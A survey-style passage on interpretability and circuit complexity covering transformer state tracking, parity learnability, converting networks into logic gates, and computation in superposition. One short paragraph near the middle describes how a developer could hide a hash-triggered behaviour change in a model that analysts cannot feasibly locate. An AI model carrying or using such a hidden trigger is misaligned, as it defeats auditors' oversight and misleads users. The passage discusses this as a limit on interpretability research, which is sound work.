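Chiang notes that every problem a finite automaton can solve is either NC1-complete or in ACC0, the class of problems solvable by constant-depth circuits whose gates can count modulo a fixed number. A fixed-depth transformer with suitable position encodings can solve those in ACC0 at every length, but none can do the same for the NC1-complete ones unless TC0 equals NC1. An analyst who knows the automaton can therefore tell in advance whether a constant-depth mechanism is plausible.

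This does not reveal which mechanism a model uses. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* reports that ordinary training does find shortcuts. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked inside language models to see which ones. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations each for three objects and for five, and trained models, mainly the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, to give the arrangement after every move. They considered four algorithms:

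- Sequential: update the arrangement one move per layer.
- Parallel: use a constant-depth method such as the one above, which is available for three objects.
- Associative: combine neighbouring blocks in rounds.
- Parity-associative: compute early on whether the arrangement is an even or odd number of swaps from the start, and find the rest by combining blocks.

The model's depth alone is evidence against the sequential algorithm. This Pythia model has 12 layers, so at one move per layer it could follow only about 12 moves, yet trained models were accurate up to roughly the training length of 100. The associative algorithm needs seven rounds for 100 moves, which fits within 12 layers. Counting layers is more informative here than the TC0 theorem because it applies to a particular model at a particular length.

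Li and colleagues got more direct evidence from activation patching. They ran the model on a sequence with a changed first move, then restored the original activations at the first few positions of one layer. If the model combines blocks in rounds, information about the first move travels twice as far with each layer, so the number of positions that must be restored to recover the correct answer grows exponentially with depth. Some models showed this pattern. Others showed the parity-associative pattern, and some of their early heads attended mostly to moves equivalent to an odd number of swaps.

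No model showed signs of the parallel algorithm, even for three objects, where theory allows it. In the parity-associative models for three objects, the six arrangements formed a triangular prism in activation space, with parity along one axis and three clusters around it. This structure resembles the pair E and K in the formulas, but parity was the only part the models computed in a fixed number of layers.

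Changing only the order of the training data could change which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pretrained Pythia models tended towards the associative algorithm, and Pythia models trained from scratch towards the parity version. Models with the associative algorithm were generally more accurate on longer sequences, although accuracy in both groups fell steeply beyond some length. Li and colleagues caution that each pattern is necessary for the corresponding algorithm but does not prove that the model uses it. They leave open whether language models track situations in ordinary text the same way.

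### Why one layer struggles with induction

Limits on depth can also be unconditional if the model is shallow enough. Induction means finding the previous occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that followed it. Two layers can do this. A head in the first layer copies each token's identity to the next position, and a head in the second looks for the position that received a copy of the current token.

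In 2024, Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky proved a limit on one-layer transformers with an argument like this one. Take a prompt made of m pairs, each a marker followed by a bit. One marker is a question mark and the others are dots. The prompt ends with another question mark, so the correct prediction is the bit after the first question mark. In a one-layer model, the bits affect the output at the final position only through each head's weighted sum of values and the total of its weights. The bits' contribution to these sums does not depend on which marker is the question mark. If two different strings of bits made the same contribution, placing the question mark just before a bit on which they differ would produce the same output for both, and one of the outputs would be wrong. The 2^m strings must therefore make 2^m different contributions, so storing the numbers in these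 sums takes at least m bits in total.

This argument does not depend on any unproved conjecture about complexity classes. It shows that no fixed one-layer transformer with a fixed number of bits per activation can perform induction at every length. The argument is weaker at realistic sizes. In a single layer as wide as GPT-2 small's, 12 heads each produce 64 sums and one total weight, at 16 bits each, which gives 12,480 bits to store the pairs. A prompt of 1,024 tokens has room for only 511 pairs, so the argument does not rule out a layer of this size that performs induction. Such a layer would still be surprising, because it would have to pack all 511 bits into the sums and the MLP would have to extract the right one.

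### Why expressible does not mean learnable

Parity is in TC0, and Strobl and colleagues list a softmax transformer, constructed by David Chiang and Peter Cholak (2022), that recognises it at every length. They also cite experiments in which transformers failed to learn parity on strings of 2 to 50 bits. The TC0 bound did not predict this failure because it concerns what some setting of the weights can compute, not whether training will find that setting.

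The difficulty comes partly from averaging. Flipping any one bit reverses the parity, but it changes an even average over n positions by only 1/n. The layers after the head must turn this change into the opposite answer, whatever the count. If a network reads parity directly from the average s/n, its output must switch between high and low n times as s/n goes from 0 to 1, so its slopes must grow with n. Small errors in the weights then make the answer wrong.

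Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that a softmax transformer with the usual form of layer normalisation cannot make its prediction error on parity shrink to zero as strings get longer. This is compatible with the construction, because recognising a string only requires the output probability to be on the correct side of ½, however narrowly. Layer normalisation can magnify a narrow margin, but practical versions add a small constant to the variance, which limits this effect. In 2024 Hahn and Mark Rofin showed that transformers whose output is sensitive to many input positions occupy isolated points in weight space, so training favours less sensitive functions.

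Parity is also hard to learn gradually. When the bits are random, knowing all but one of them gives no information about the parity, so a network that has learned to count the ones in most of the string still does no better than chance.

However, Li and colleagues' parity-associative models did learn the parity of their permutations for sequences of up to 100 moves, before they learned the arrangements themselves. One difference is that these models had to output an answer after every move, so each long sequence also contained all the shorter problems. That probably made partial solutions useful. Li and colleagues could also push models towards the parity-associative algorithm by first training them to predict parity alone.

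*The Parallelism Tradeoff* proposes using transformers to test conjectures in complexity theory. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest training a transformer on a problem believed to lie outside TC0. Perfect performance on harder instances than those in training would hint that the problem is in TC0 after all. Failure would be only weak evidence that the problem is outside TC0, because transformers can fail to learn problems inside it, as models have with parity, which is known to be in TC0. Success would also be weak evidence unless the test instances were long enough to rule out methods like pairwise combination, which lets a 12-layer model handle thousands of moves whether or not the problem is in TC0.

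## Turning a trained network into logic gates

Any neural network that runs on a digital computer is equivalent to a Boolean circuit, provided its inputs have a maximum length. The input, like every weight and activation, then fits in a fixed number of bits, and every operation turns bits into bits. Writing out the gates for each operation gives an acyclic circuit that matches the network on every input, as long as it copies the rounding and the order of additions. The circuits in the TC0 proof use enormous lookup tables. Ordinary arithmetic circuits are far smaller, but still much too large to read.

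### The cost of an exact conversion

Most of the gates go into multiplying activations by weights. An array multiplier works like long multiplication on paper. For two 8-bit numbers, 64 AND gates multiply each bit of one by each bit of the other, and 48 full adders and 8 half adders sum the resulting rows. A full adder adds three bits with two XORs, two ANDs and an OR, while a half adder adds two bits with an XOR and an AND. Counting XOR as a single gate, the total is

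64 + 48·5 + 8·2 = 320

A billion weights therefore need 3.2 × 10^11 gates for multiplication. Adding the products with 32-bit adders takes about 160 more gates per product, which brings the total to about 4.8 × 10^11 gates for one token. An acyclic circuit cannot reuse its gates, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens needs about 1,000 copies of the circuit.

Once training has fixed the weights, the circuit can be simplified. An AND gate with a constant input either passes its other input on or always outputs 0, so all 64 AND gates can be removed, along with every row where the weight has a 0. A random 8-bit weight has four 1s on average. Summing four rows takes three additions of about 40 gates each, so the average number of gates per multiplication falls from 320 to about 120. The circuit for the whole network still has more than 10^11 gates.

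Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) carried out part of such a conversion on BERT-base, a language model with 109 million parameters. In *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate*, they built an exact multiplier for an 8-bit floating-point format. It consists of 240 AND terms and gave the right product for all 64,516 pairs of finite numbers. When they used it for the model's attention products, every prediction on their validation and test data stayed the same.

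An exact conversion preserves everything the network does, including its mistakes, but the gates are harder to understand than the weights. An analyst can recognise a row of 768 weights as a weighted sum. The same row in gates has about 92,000 adder parts, and the analyst would first have to work out that they multiply and add. To get a readable circuit, researchers have restricted the network, trained it differently or accepted a loss of accuracy.

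### Compiling neurons into small circuits

Some neurons are already close to logic. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, studied networks whose inputs are bits and whose neurons are threshold gates. One of their examples outputs 1 when

1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52

The neuron fires if either A or B is 1 when C is 0, but only if both are 1 when C is 1. It is therefore a majority gate on A, B and NOT C, and the exact weights no longer matter.

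For larger neurons, the method builds a decision diagram, a flowchart that tests the inputs one at a time in a fixed order. When the weights are whole numbers, the diagram only has to track the running total. With n inputs, a threshold T and weights w_i, it needs at most a constant times n·W nodes, where W = |T| + Σ|w_i|. Each extra decimal digit of precision multiplies W by about ten.

The next step joins the neurons' circuits and compiles the whole network into a form that makes some questions easy to answer. In this form, the inputs to an AND gate never share a variable, and at most one input to an OR gate is 1 at a time. A program can therefore count the input combinations that make the circuit output 1 by multiplying at each AND and adding at each OR, with a small correction for variables missing from a branch. In the example, the neuron fires on three combinations with C = 0 and one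 with C = 1, or four of the eight in total.

Shi, Shih and colleagues applied this to small convolutional networks that tell two handwritten digits apart in black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. A network that distinguished 0 from 1 was 98.74% accurate and compiled into 5,900 nodes. The compilation is exact, so any loss of accuracy comes earlier, when step functions replace the smooth activations used in training.

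The compiled circuit let the researchers prove facts that no test set could establish. For one image of a 0, three white pixels guaranteed the answer 0 whatever the other 253 pixels were, so the researchers could fill in the rest to look like a 1. They also compared two networks for the digits 1 and 2, with accuracies of 98.18% and 96.93%. Over all 2^256 possible images, the minimum number of pixel flips needed to change the answer averaged 11.77 for the first network and 3.62 for the second.

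These are facts about the network's function. The compiled circuit need not keep the network's hidden neurons, so it can show that three pixels determine the answer without showing how the network combines them. The method is also limited in scale. In a separate test on single neurons with 256 inputs, two digits of precision kept accuracy at 98.6%, but all ten attempts with five digits ran out of memory.

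### Training the gates directly

*Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) avoids conversion by training a network made of gates from the start. Each node takes its inputs from two earlier nodes, chosen at random and then fixed, and training selects which of the 16 functions of two bits it computes.

Gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly, so during training each signal is a number between 0 and 1, which the method treats as a probability. AND becomes ab and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. (At a = b = ½ this XOR gives ½, where the two ReLU versions gave 1 and 0.) Each node has 16 adjustable numbers w_i and outputs a weighted average of all 16 functions f_i:

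Σ_i p_i·f_i(a, b), where p_i = e^(w_i) / Σ_j e^(w_j)

After training, each node keeps only its most probable function. By then, most nodes have nearly all their probability on one function, and discarding the others lowered accuracy by less than 0.1% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. To classify an image, the network counts the 1s in each digit's group of output nodes.

With 384,000 gates, the network reached 98.47% accuracy on MNIST, about the same as a conventional network with 22.6 million parameters. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it did much worse, reaching 62.14% with 5.12 million gates. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, raised this to 86.29% with 61 million gates by applying small trees of gates across the whole image and initialising most gates to pass one input through unchanged. Later versions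 also learn the connections, according to *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026), which trains such networks to imitate conventional ones.

This work aims mainly to make networks faster, and converting a network into gates does not by itself make it understandable. In a four-layer CIFAR-10 model, Petersen and colleagues found many ANDs and ORs in the first layer, many nodes in the middle layers that copied or negated one input, and mostly XORs and their negations in the last layer. Knowing which gates each layer uses does not identify any feature or algorithm.

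### Extracting a program

A loop can make a description much shorter than a circuit. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, turned recurrent networks into short Python programs with a method called MIPS. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a hidden vector at each step:

h_i = f(h_(i−1), x_i)

y_i = g(h_i)

For each task, the method looks for the smallest network that makes no errors on the test data. It then simplifies the weights, groups the hidden vectors into clusters, labels the clusters with bits or whole numbers, and searches for short formulas that reproduce f and g.

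In a network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden vectors formed four clusters, which encode the current output digit and the carry as one bit each. The extracted program takes the carry b and the next two input bits, c and d. It sets the new digit to b XOR c XOR d and the new carry to 1 when b + c + d > 1. This is a full adder, the component that appears 48 times in the 8-bit multiplier, with a stored carry. An exact conversion of the network would need a multiplier for every weight, while the extracted program needs only five gates and some storage.

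The simplification step matters because many sets of weights give the same behaviour. For example, multiplying the hidden vector by any invertible matrix doesn't change the output if later weights undo it. For a network that sums the last five numbers, the program extracted without simplification was full of constants such as 190 and 480, while the program extracted with simplification stored five numbers and added them.

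The method solved 32 of 62 tasks, using hidden vectors with 1 to 81 dimensions. A task counted as solved only if the program was 100% accurate, and the benchmark excluded tasks the networks had failed to learn. Michaud and colleagues also proved that their addition program is correct for all binary numbers. The proof applies to the network only if its hidden vectors stay close to the four clusters on untested inputs.

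Some failures came from noise, which put a few wrong entries in the tables. Others happened because the network stored information in a continuous variable, as in the tasks where the correct output is the most frequent number so far.

### Turning a language model into rules

Li, Fan and colleagues attempted a much larger conversion in November 2026, in what they call a preliminary version. They started with BERT-base and the 82-million-parameter DistilGPT2, both trained to sort tweets into four emotions. In the converted model, each token has one of a limited set of states instead of a vector. Small tables of whole numbers score pairs of tokens, and each attention head selects the tokens with scores close to the highest. Rules of the form "if these conditions hold, move to this state" then update the tokens, and the conditions that hold at the last layer count as votes for an emotion.

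The researchers convert the network one block at a time, starting at the output. After replacing each block with logic, they retrain the blocks below to work with it. They use only training tweets that the original model classified correctly, so that the circuit does not use its limited capacity to copy the model's errors.

The DistilGPT2 circuit correctly classifies "So exhausted I could cry", followed by a crying emoji, as sadness, and its conditions show how it reached that answer more explicitly than the original weights do. Of the 73 conditions that hold, the strongest is that one head selects a token in a particular state, which adds 127 votes for sadness and subtracts 57 from joy. That token is part of the emoji, and it reached its state through a rule with five conditions, two of which hold because heads select "cry".

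The accuracy figures are less encouraging:

| Method | Starting point | Accuracy | Size of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling threshold neurons | Small convolutional network, digits 0 and 1 | 98.74%, with exact compilation | 5,900 nodes |
| Training gates directly | No earlier network, MNIST | 98.47% | 384,000 gates |
| Extracting programs | Recurrent networks, 62 tasks | 100% on 32 tasks | A few lines of Python each |
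| Converting to rules | DistilGPT2, tweets | 74.7% before, 66.5% after | 240,439 literals and 47.9 million bits of tables |
| Converting to rules | BERT-base, tweets | 77.8% before, 70.0% after | 476,916 literals and 29.6 million bits of tables |

A literal is one condition, or its negation, in a rule or table. A simple model that only adds up a weight for each word piece scored 64.0%. DistilGPT2 dropped to 57.4% in a second version of the conversion, where learned rules also replace the scores that select tokens.

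A circuit meant to explain the original model should also be judged by how often it agrees with that model, rather than by its accuracy. The main DistilGPT2 circuit gave the same answer as the original on 69.5% of test tweets, compared with 65.3% for the word-piece model. With only the top one to three blocks converted, the hybrid was slightly more accurate than the original but agreed with it only 82% to 91% of the time. The lower blocks were also retrained before they were converted, so their rules describe the retrained blocks rather than the original ones. The circuit is therefore a readable classifier derived from DistilGPT2, but it provides only weak evidence about how DistilGPT2 itself works.

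### Are general circuits too hard to understand?

The equivalence between networks and Boolean circuits also supports an argument against mechanistic interpretability. Trained networks are Boolean circuits, and their continuous values matter only for gradient descent. Understanding arbitrary circuits is too hard, as the weak lower bounds in complexity theory suggest. Training selects for performance, which doesn't require tidy circuits or similar circuits in different networks. A general method for reading trained networks will therefore fail, although researchers might extract useful algorithms from particular networks.

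The first premise is true for the exact conversion, and low precision often does little harm. After Li, Fan and colleagues reduced the inputs to BERT's multiplications to 8 bits, it gave the same answer as before on 99.1% of test tweets. But an 8-bit number still has up to 256 values, and a network can use them as quantities, as in the recurrent networks that MIPS failed on and the bracket-counting circuit that Gao and colleagues found. "Take the average of this signal" is a short description in arithmetic but a very long one in gates. So the network may have a simpler description even if the gates are unreadable.

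Lower bounds are poor evidence for the second premise, because they concern whether a small circuit exists, not how hard it is to understand a given one. There is better evidence. Shi, Shih and colleagues point out that even deciding whether a single threshold neuron ignores one of its inputs is NP-hard, so a fast method that always worked would solve every problem in NP quickly. (None of these questions is undecidable for a fixed circuit, because a program could in principle try every input.)

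Someone can understand a circuit without being able to answer every question about it. For example, engineers know exactly what an array multiplier does and why, but finding two inputs greater than 1 that produce a given output means factoring that output, which most experts believe is hard for ordinary computers when the numbers are large.

The step from arbitrary circuits to trained ones is the weakest part of the argument. If P differs from NP, NP-hardness rules out a fast method that works on every case, but the cases produced by training may be easier. Compiling threshold neurons is also NP-hard, yet the digit networks compiled into 203 to 5,900 nodes. Almost every function of 256 bits would need an astronomically large circuit. In the network for 0 and 1, most pixels could push the answer in only one direction. Training also seems more likely to produce some solutions than others. Hahn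 and Rofin found that it tends to produce functions that are less sensitive to individual inputs, and the permutation-tracking models that Li, Guo and Andreas studied mostly learned one of two algorithms.

This evidence comes mainly from small networks, several of which researchers had designed or selected to be simple. A preference for simple functions does not guarantee simple implementations, because a network can spread one gate over many shared neurons. The DistilGPT2 circuit's poor agreement could mean that the model has no short description in rules, or only that this method did not find one. The argument rules out a fast method that works on every possible network, but whether one can work on most trained networks is an empirical question.

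Worst cases matter more when someone has a reason to create them. A developer could add a component that hashes the prompt with a cryptographic hash function and changes the model's behaviour when the hash matches a stored value. The added circuit would be small, but if the hash function is secure, nobody could feasibly work out which prompt triggers it. An analyst who recognised the hash function and the comparison would still learn that the model has a hidden trigger.

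## Logic gates that share neurons

A neural network can carry out a Boolean circuit by spreading each gate across several neurons, rather than giving any gate its own neuron. Each neuron takes part in many gates. The idea grew out of superposition, a way of storing more features in a vector than the vector has dimensions.

### More features than dimensions

Suppose a network has to store three features in two numbers. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, with the three directions 120° apart, and add up the directions of the features that are present. The reading for each feature is the dot product of this sum with the feature's direction. If only the first feature is present, the readings are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0. If two features are present, each has a reading of only ½, because the other contributes −½. This unwanted effect of one feature on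 another's reading is called interference.

Interference is weaker in higher dimensions. Two random directions in d dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a dot product of about 1/√d. When k features are present, the interference on any one reading is about √(k/d). With the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small and 20 features present, the interference is about 0.16. It depends mainly on the number of features present at once rather than the total number. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are present on any input. When features are sparse, the number that fit can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

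In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many dimensions a vector needs for a separate threshold gate to read the AND of each pair of stored features. For a million features, of which 20 are present, their approximate formulas give between 3,200 and 5,400 dimensions, depending on how the gates' thresholds are set and how strictly errors are counted. Reading every pair this way still takes half a trillion gates, one for each AND. Computation in superposition aims to reduce the number of gates as well as dimensions.

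### Twenty-eight ANDs in fourteen neurons

One ReLU neuron can compute the AND of two bits, as ReLU(a + b − 1) does in the counting network for XOR, but doing this for every pair takes one neuron per pair. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, use fewer by letting each neuron read a whole group of inputs:

ReLU(sum of the inputs in the group − 1)

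This neuron outputs 0 unless at least two inputs in its group are on. To read the AND of x₁ and x₂, one averages the outputs of all neurons whose groups contain both inputs.

Hänni and colleagues choose the groups at random, but in a small example we can choose them by hand. We can put eight inputs at the corners of a cube and use groups of four corners: the six faces, the six rectangles that cut diagonally through the cube, and the two tetrahedra formed by taking every other corner. This gives 14 neurons for 28 pairs of inputs. Any two corners are together in exactly three groups, and any three corners are together in exactly one.

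If only x₁ and x₂ are on, the three neurons that read both output 1 and the other 11 output 0. The reading for x₁ AND x₂ is therefore 1. The reading for x₁ AND x₃ should be 0, but one of its three neurons also reads x₂, so the average is ⅓. The readings depend on how many inputs are on:

| Inputs on | Reading if both members of the pair are on | If one is on | If neither is on |
|---|---|---|---|
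| 2 | 1 | ⅓ | 0 or ⅓ |
| 3 | 1⅓ | ⅔ | 0 or ⅓ |
| 4 | 1⅔ | 1 | ⅓ or ⅔ |

With up to three inputs on, a cutoff of ⅚ gives the right answer for all 28 pairs. With four on, no fixed cutoff works, because a pair with only one member on can give a reading of 1, the same reading as a true AND when only two inputs are on.

A threshold gate could compute x₁ AND x₂ directly from the inputs, so the hidden layer may seem unnecessary. Its advantage is that a later unit can add up several ANDs. Suppose at most two inputs are on and the unit should compute

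(x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄)

The sum of the two readings is at least 1 when this is true and at most ⅔ when it is false, so one threshold gate can distinguish the two cases. No single threshold gate can do so from the inputs alone, for much the same reason that none can compute XOR. The weights of x₁ and x₂ would have to reach the threshold together, as would those of x₃ and x₄, while the pairs x₁, x₃ and x₂, x₄ would each have to fall short. This is impossible because the first two pairs have the same total weight as the last two.

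### Random groups and random weights

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron is connected to each input with probability 0.1. Any two inputs share about 100 neurons, and a third input is also connected to about ten of those. If only x₁ and x₃ are on, the reading for x₁ AND x₂ is therefore about 0.1 instead of 0, though it is higher for some combinations of inputs. The network computes 499,500 ANDs this way, or about 50 per neuron.

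With a million neurons, the probability can drop to 0.01. Two inputs still share about 100 neurons, but the interference falls to about 0.01. The error is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of neurons. The number of inputs, m, matters only because more inputs mean more chances of an unlucky combination. Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed error and a fixed limit on how many inputs are on, n only has to grow as a power of log m. If the inputs are in superposition too, about √m neurons are enough.

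These results describe how the number of neurons grows with the number of inputs, and the savings may not appear at small sizes. The proof of the first result uses a constant times (log m)⁸/ε² neurons for an error of ε. If the constant is 1 and ε is 0.1, this is more than one neuron per pair of inputs until there are roughly 400,000 inputs. The example with 10,000 neurons does better because it allows some unlucky combinations.

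Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already contains the AND of every pair of inputs. In a simplified case, each neuron has no bias and gives each input a weight of +1 or −1 at random. The AND of x₁ and x₂ is then the average output of the neurons that give them the same sign, minus the average output of those that give them opposite signs. If only x₁ is on, half the neurons in each set output 1, so the difference is 0. If both are on, the same-sign neurons output 2 or 0, which averages 1, and the opposite-sign neurons all output 0, so the difference is 1.

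Researchers often test for a feature with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict the feature. A probe for "x₁ AND x₂" can succeed on this layer even though nobody trained the layer to compute AND and no later layer has to use it. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that the AND is part of the network's circuit.

### How errors grow and how to remove them

An error of 0.1 in one layer is harmless if a cutoff follows immediately. In a deep circuit, though, the next layer computes with the slightly wrong values and adds interference of its own. Hänni and colleagues note that the error can grow exponentially with depth, so they insert correction layers based on a function like

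3·ReLU(x − ⅓) − 3·ReLU(x − ⅔)

This equals 0 for any x below ⅓ and 1 for any x above ⅔, so it turns 0.1 into 0 and 0.9 into 1. Gates in a chip restore voltages in the same way.

A network with more features than neurons cannot round each feature separately, so the correction layer writes each feature to a small random set of neurons, with random signs, and rounds every neuron to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2. Few features are on, so a neuron rarely receives more than two of them. Each neuron also receives small errors from all the other features assigned to it. These partly cancel because their signs are random, and rounding removes what is left if the total is below ⅓. With m features and n neurons, a typical reading error is about 1/√n, and each neuron receives errors from about m/√n features, which add up to roughly √m/n^(3/4). The total stays small only if m is below about n^1.5.

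A network that alternates AND layers with correction layers can use about m^(2/3) neurons per layer to carry out a deep Boolean circuit with m gates per layer, though it may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. The construction requires every layer of the circuit to be sparse, with only a few gates outputting 1. Many ordinary circuits are not sparse. For example, when a binary adder adds random numbers, about half of its sum bits are 1.

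### How many gates can fit

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove lower and upper bounds on the size of such networks. They consider an architecture that can compute any list of m′ pairwise ANDs with suitable parameters.

The lower bound comes from counting. A list of m′ different ANDs can be arranged in m′! orders, and each order is a different function, so most of these functions need at least log₂(m′!) bits of parameters. This number grows in proportion to m′ log m′ and is about 18.5 million bits for a million ANDs. If each weight has 8 bits, that is 2.3 million weights, and a square matrix of that size connects 1,520 neurons to 1,520 others. In general, the number of neurons must grow at least in proportion to √(m′ log m′). A similar bound holds if the network may be wrong on a constant fraction of the inputs, as long as that fraction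 is below half.

For the upper bound, Adler and Shavit construct an error-free network with a constant number of layers and about √m′·log m′ neurons. Its inputs and outputs are both in superposition, so copies can be chained to form deeper circuits.

| | Neurons, up to a constant factor | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | √(m′ log m′) | Order of outputs matters; square matrices; constant number of layers and bits per parameter |
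| Upper bound | √m′·log m′ | At most a constant number of inputs on; ReLU layers |
| Storage without computation | log m′ | Few features present at once |

The limit on how many inputs can be on at once is a serious restriction, because the size of the construction grows exponentially with that number. But some such restriction is probably unavoidable. Adler and Shavit credit Ryan Williams with observing that a single layer that computed these ANDs for every combination of inputs, with even a modest saving in neurons, would refute the orthogonal vectors conjecture, which concerns how long it takes to find two bit vectors in a list that have no 1s in the same position.

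Hänni and colleagues compute all m(m − 1)/2 ANDs with about √m neurons, far fewer than the lower bound seems to allow. The two results are consistent because a network that makes every AND available, in no particular order, computes only one function for each m, and the counting argument doesn't limit how small such a network can be. The readout weights select a particular AND, and Hänni and colleagues don't count them in the network's size.

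For the same reason, the bound does not strictly apply to a trained model, which computes one function and might have a short description. But it suggests that the number of weights, rather than neurons, limits how many unrelated gates a network can compute.

### From gates to whole circuits

Bushnaq and Mendel extended the idea from single gates to small networks in *Circuits in Superposition*. A large network can contain many small networks that share its neurons, as long as only a few of the small networks are active on any input. They concluded that the number of small networks that fit depends on the number of parameters. Some of their mathematics was wrong, because errors in the computation grew too fast from layer to layer.

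A follow-up post, *Circuits in Superposition 2 Now with Less Wrong Math*, corrects the construction. Suppose T small circuits, each with d neurons per layer, share a network with D neurons per layer, and z of them are active. Each small neuron has copies on several large neurons, and two circuits never share more than one of the large neurons assigned to a given small neuron. The worst errors take two layers to appear. In the first layer, signals from the active circuits leak into inactive ones. In the second, the many inactive circuits pass this noise back to the active ones. From then on, the error at layer l is about

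√((l − 1)·z·T·d²/D²)

This formula assumes that each inactive circuit does not respond to small inputs; otherwise, the noise would quickly overwhelm the signal. Allowing for worst cases, the formula limits T to about D²/(z²d²), ignoring logarithms and constants.

*Rotations in Superposition* (December 2025) shows how much the ignored factors matter. It tested hand-coded circuits that each rotate a two-dimensional vector if an on–off signal is 1. Two of the four neurons in each circuit only kept that signal clean. With D = 1,000 and d = 4, a network without superposition has room for 250 circuits, while the formula suggests up to 62,500 if one is active at a time. In practice, it was hard to fit even about 500 without noise ruining the computation within a few layers. When noise switches on a circuit that should be off, that circuit adds more noise, so errors spread quickly.

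Better designs may exist. A later post, *Ping pong computation in superposition*, describes a construction with no noise, but only for one active circuit at a time.

### Do trained networks compute this way?

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The best-known test case is a toy model from 2025 that appeared to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse inputs with only 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) attributes the model's success to a flaw in the set-up. The architecture mixed some of the other inputs into each target value, and the model exploited this. Without this mixing, the model did no better than a simple network that computes 50 of the functions and ignores the other 50.

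The choice of loss function affects which functions a network learns. The original model minimised squared error, which can favour ignoring half of the functions. Suppose a network can either make an error of 1 on 50 functions and none on the other 50, or an error of 0.8 on all 100. The squared errors add up to 50 for the first option and 64 for the second, so squared error favours the first. The fourth powers add up to 50 and about 41, so a loss based on them favours the second. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) trained networks to minimise the fourth power of the error and found that they learned all 100 functions about equally well. All the other exponents above 2 that it tried, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), the network trained on the fourth power represents each feature with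 a small set of neurons, much as the theoretical constructions do.

Adler and Shavit's construction gives each AND its own random set of neurons, which both of its inputs write to. They report that their later study with Dan Alistarh found the same mechanism in small networks after ordinary training. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which trained small networks to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, describes the resulting circuits as dense, whereas Hänni and colleagues' construction connects each neuron to only a small share of the inputs.

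A one-layer model may not need sparse connections, because the worst noise appears only in the second layer. Preliminary experiments reported in the second *Circuits in Superposition* post support this. One-layer models learned to use a small subset of neurons for each circuit only when the training inputs were noisy.

Evidence from language models is more limited. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-2 small in which slightly changing an activation vector barely affected the output, as one would expect if the model corrects errors. They call this weak evidence. A network could be insensitive to small changes for other reasons. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* cites newer perturbation experiments that found signs of error correction for specific features in large language models.

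Even if language models compute in superposition, they may be far from the theoretical limit. In *Rotations in Superposition*, Lucius Bushnaq reports very early results from splitting the weights of models like GPT-2 small into independent parts. These models rarely seemed to have more parts than neurons in a layer, possibly because the things a model has learned are not independent. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" both lead to "Paris", so one circuit could handle both.

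### Where to look for the circuit

In the cube example, a list of 28 AND gates describes the hidden layer exactly, apart from interference, and is shorter and clearer than a description of what each neuron does. But an analyst can't find these gates by looking at individual neurons, because a neuron that reads one face of the cube responds to any of six pairs. Ablating that neuron weakens those six gates but doesn't remove any, since each gate still has two neurons left.

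To remove x₁ AND x₂ completely, the analyst has to ablate all three of its neurons. This also removes one neuron from each of 15 other gates, whose readings fall from 1 to ⅔. Ablating single connections instead would still affect other gates, because the connection from x₁ to any one of these neurons serves three gates.

Most published circuits consist of attention heads or neurons, and ablation tests on them assume that one can remove a part without damaging much else. If gates share neurons, a small subgraph may fail such a test even though the proposed Boolean circuit is correct, and a large subgraph may pass because it contains the neurons of many unrelated gates.

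Changing a direction on a particular input can be more precise. When only x₁ and x₂ are on, their three shared neurons each output 1 and the rest output 0. Subtracting 1 from each of the three turns off the AND of x₁ and x₂, and no other gate is on that the change could turn off. This is one argument for building circuits from features instead of neurons.

Features may not be enough, however, because the small circuits need not line up with the layers of the large network, as Bushnaq and Mendel point out. One step of a small circuit could be spread over several layers, and the activations at any single layer would then contain many half-finished results. In Bushnaq and Mendel's construction, the weights of the large network are a sum of contributions, one from each small circuit. If trained networks have the same structure, researchers could look for circuits by splitting up the weights,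 without first choosing a set of neurons, heads or features.

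## Smallest circuits and unique circuits

When several subgraphs of a network reproduce the same behaviour, the smallest is the obvious choice. Complexity theorists and chip designers also look for small circuits, but they can use any gates they like, whereas interpretability researchers can only keep or discard parts the network already has.

| Field | Starting point | Parts allowed | What must stay the same |
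|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity theory | A function's truth table | Any gates | The output on every input |
| Logic synthesis | A netlist | Any gates the technology offers | The output on every allowed input |
| Interpretability | A trained network and a task | Only parts of that network | The behaviour on the task's inputs, within a tolerance |

Suppose a network has one component that outputs x₁ and another that outputs x₁ XOR x₂, and it XORs the two. The result is always x₂, so a complexity theorist or good synthesis software would replace the whole network with a wire from x₂. But neither component outputs x₂ by itself, so the smallest faithful subgraph is the entire network. That subgraph is larger than the function requires, but it shows how this network computes its answer.

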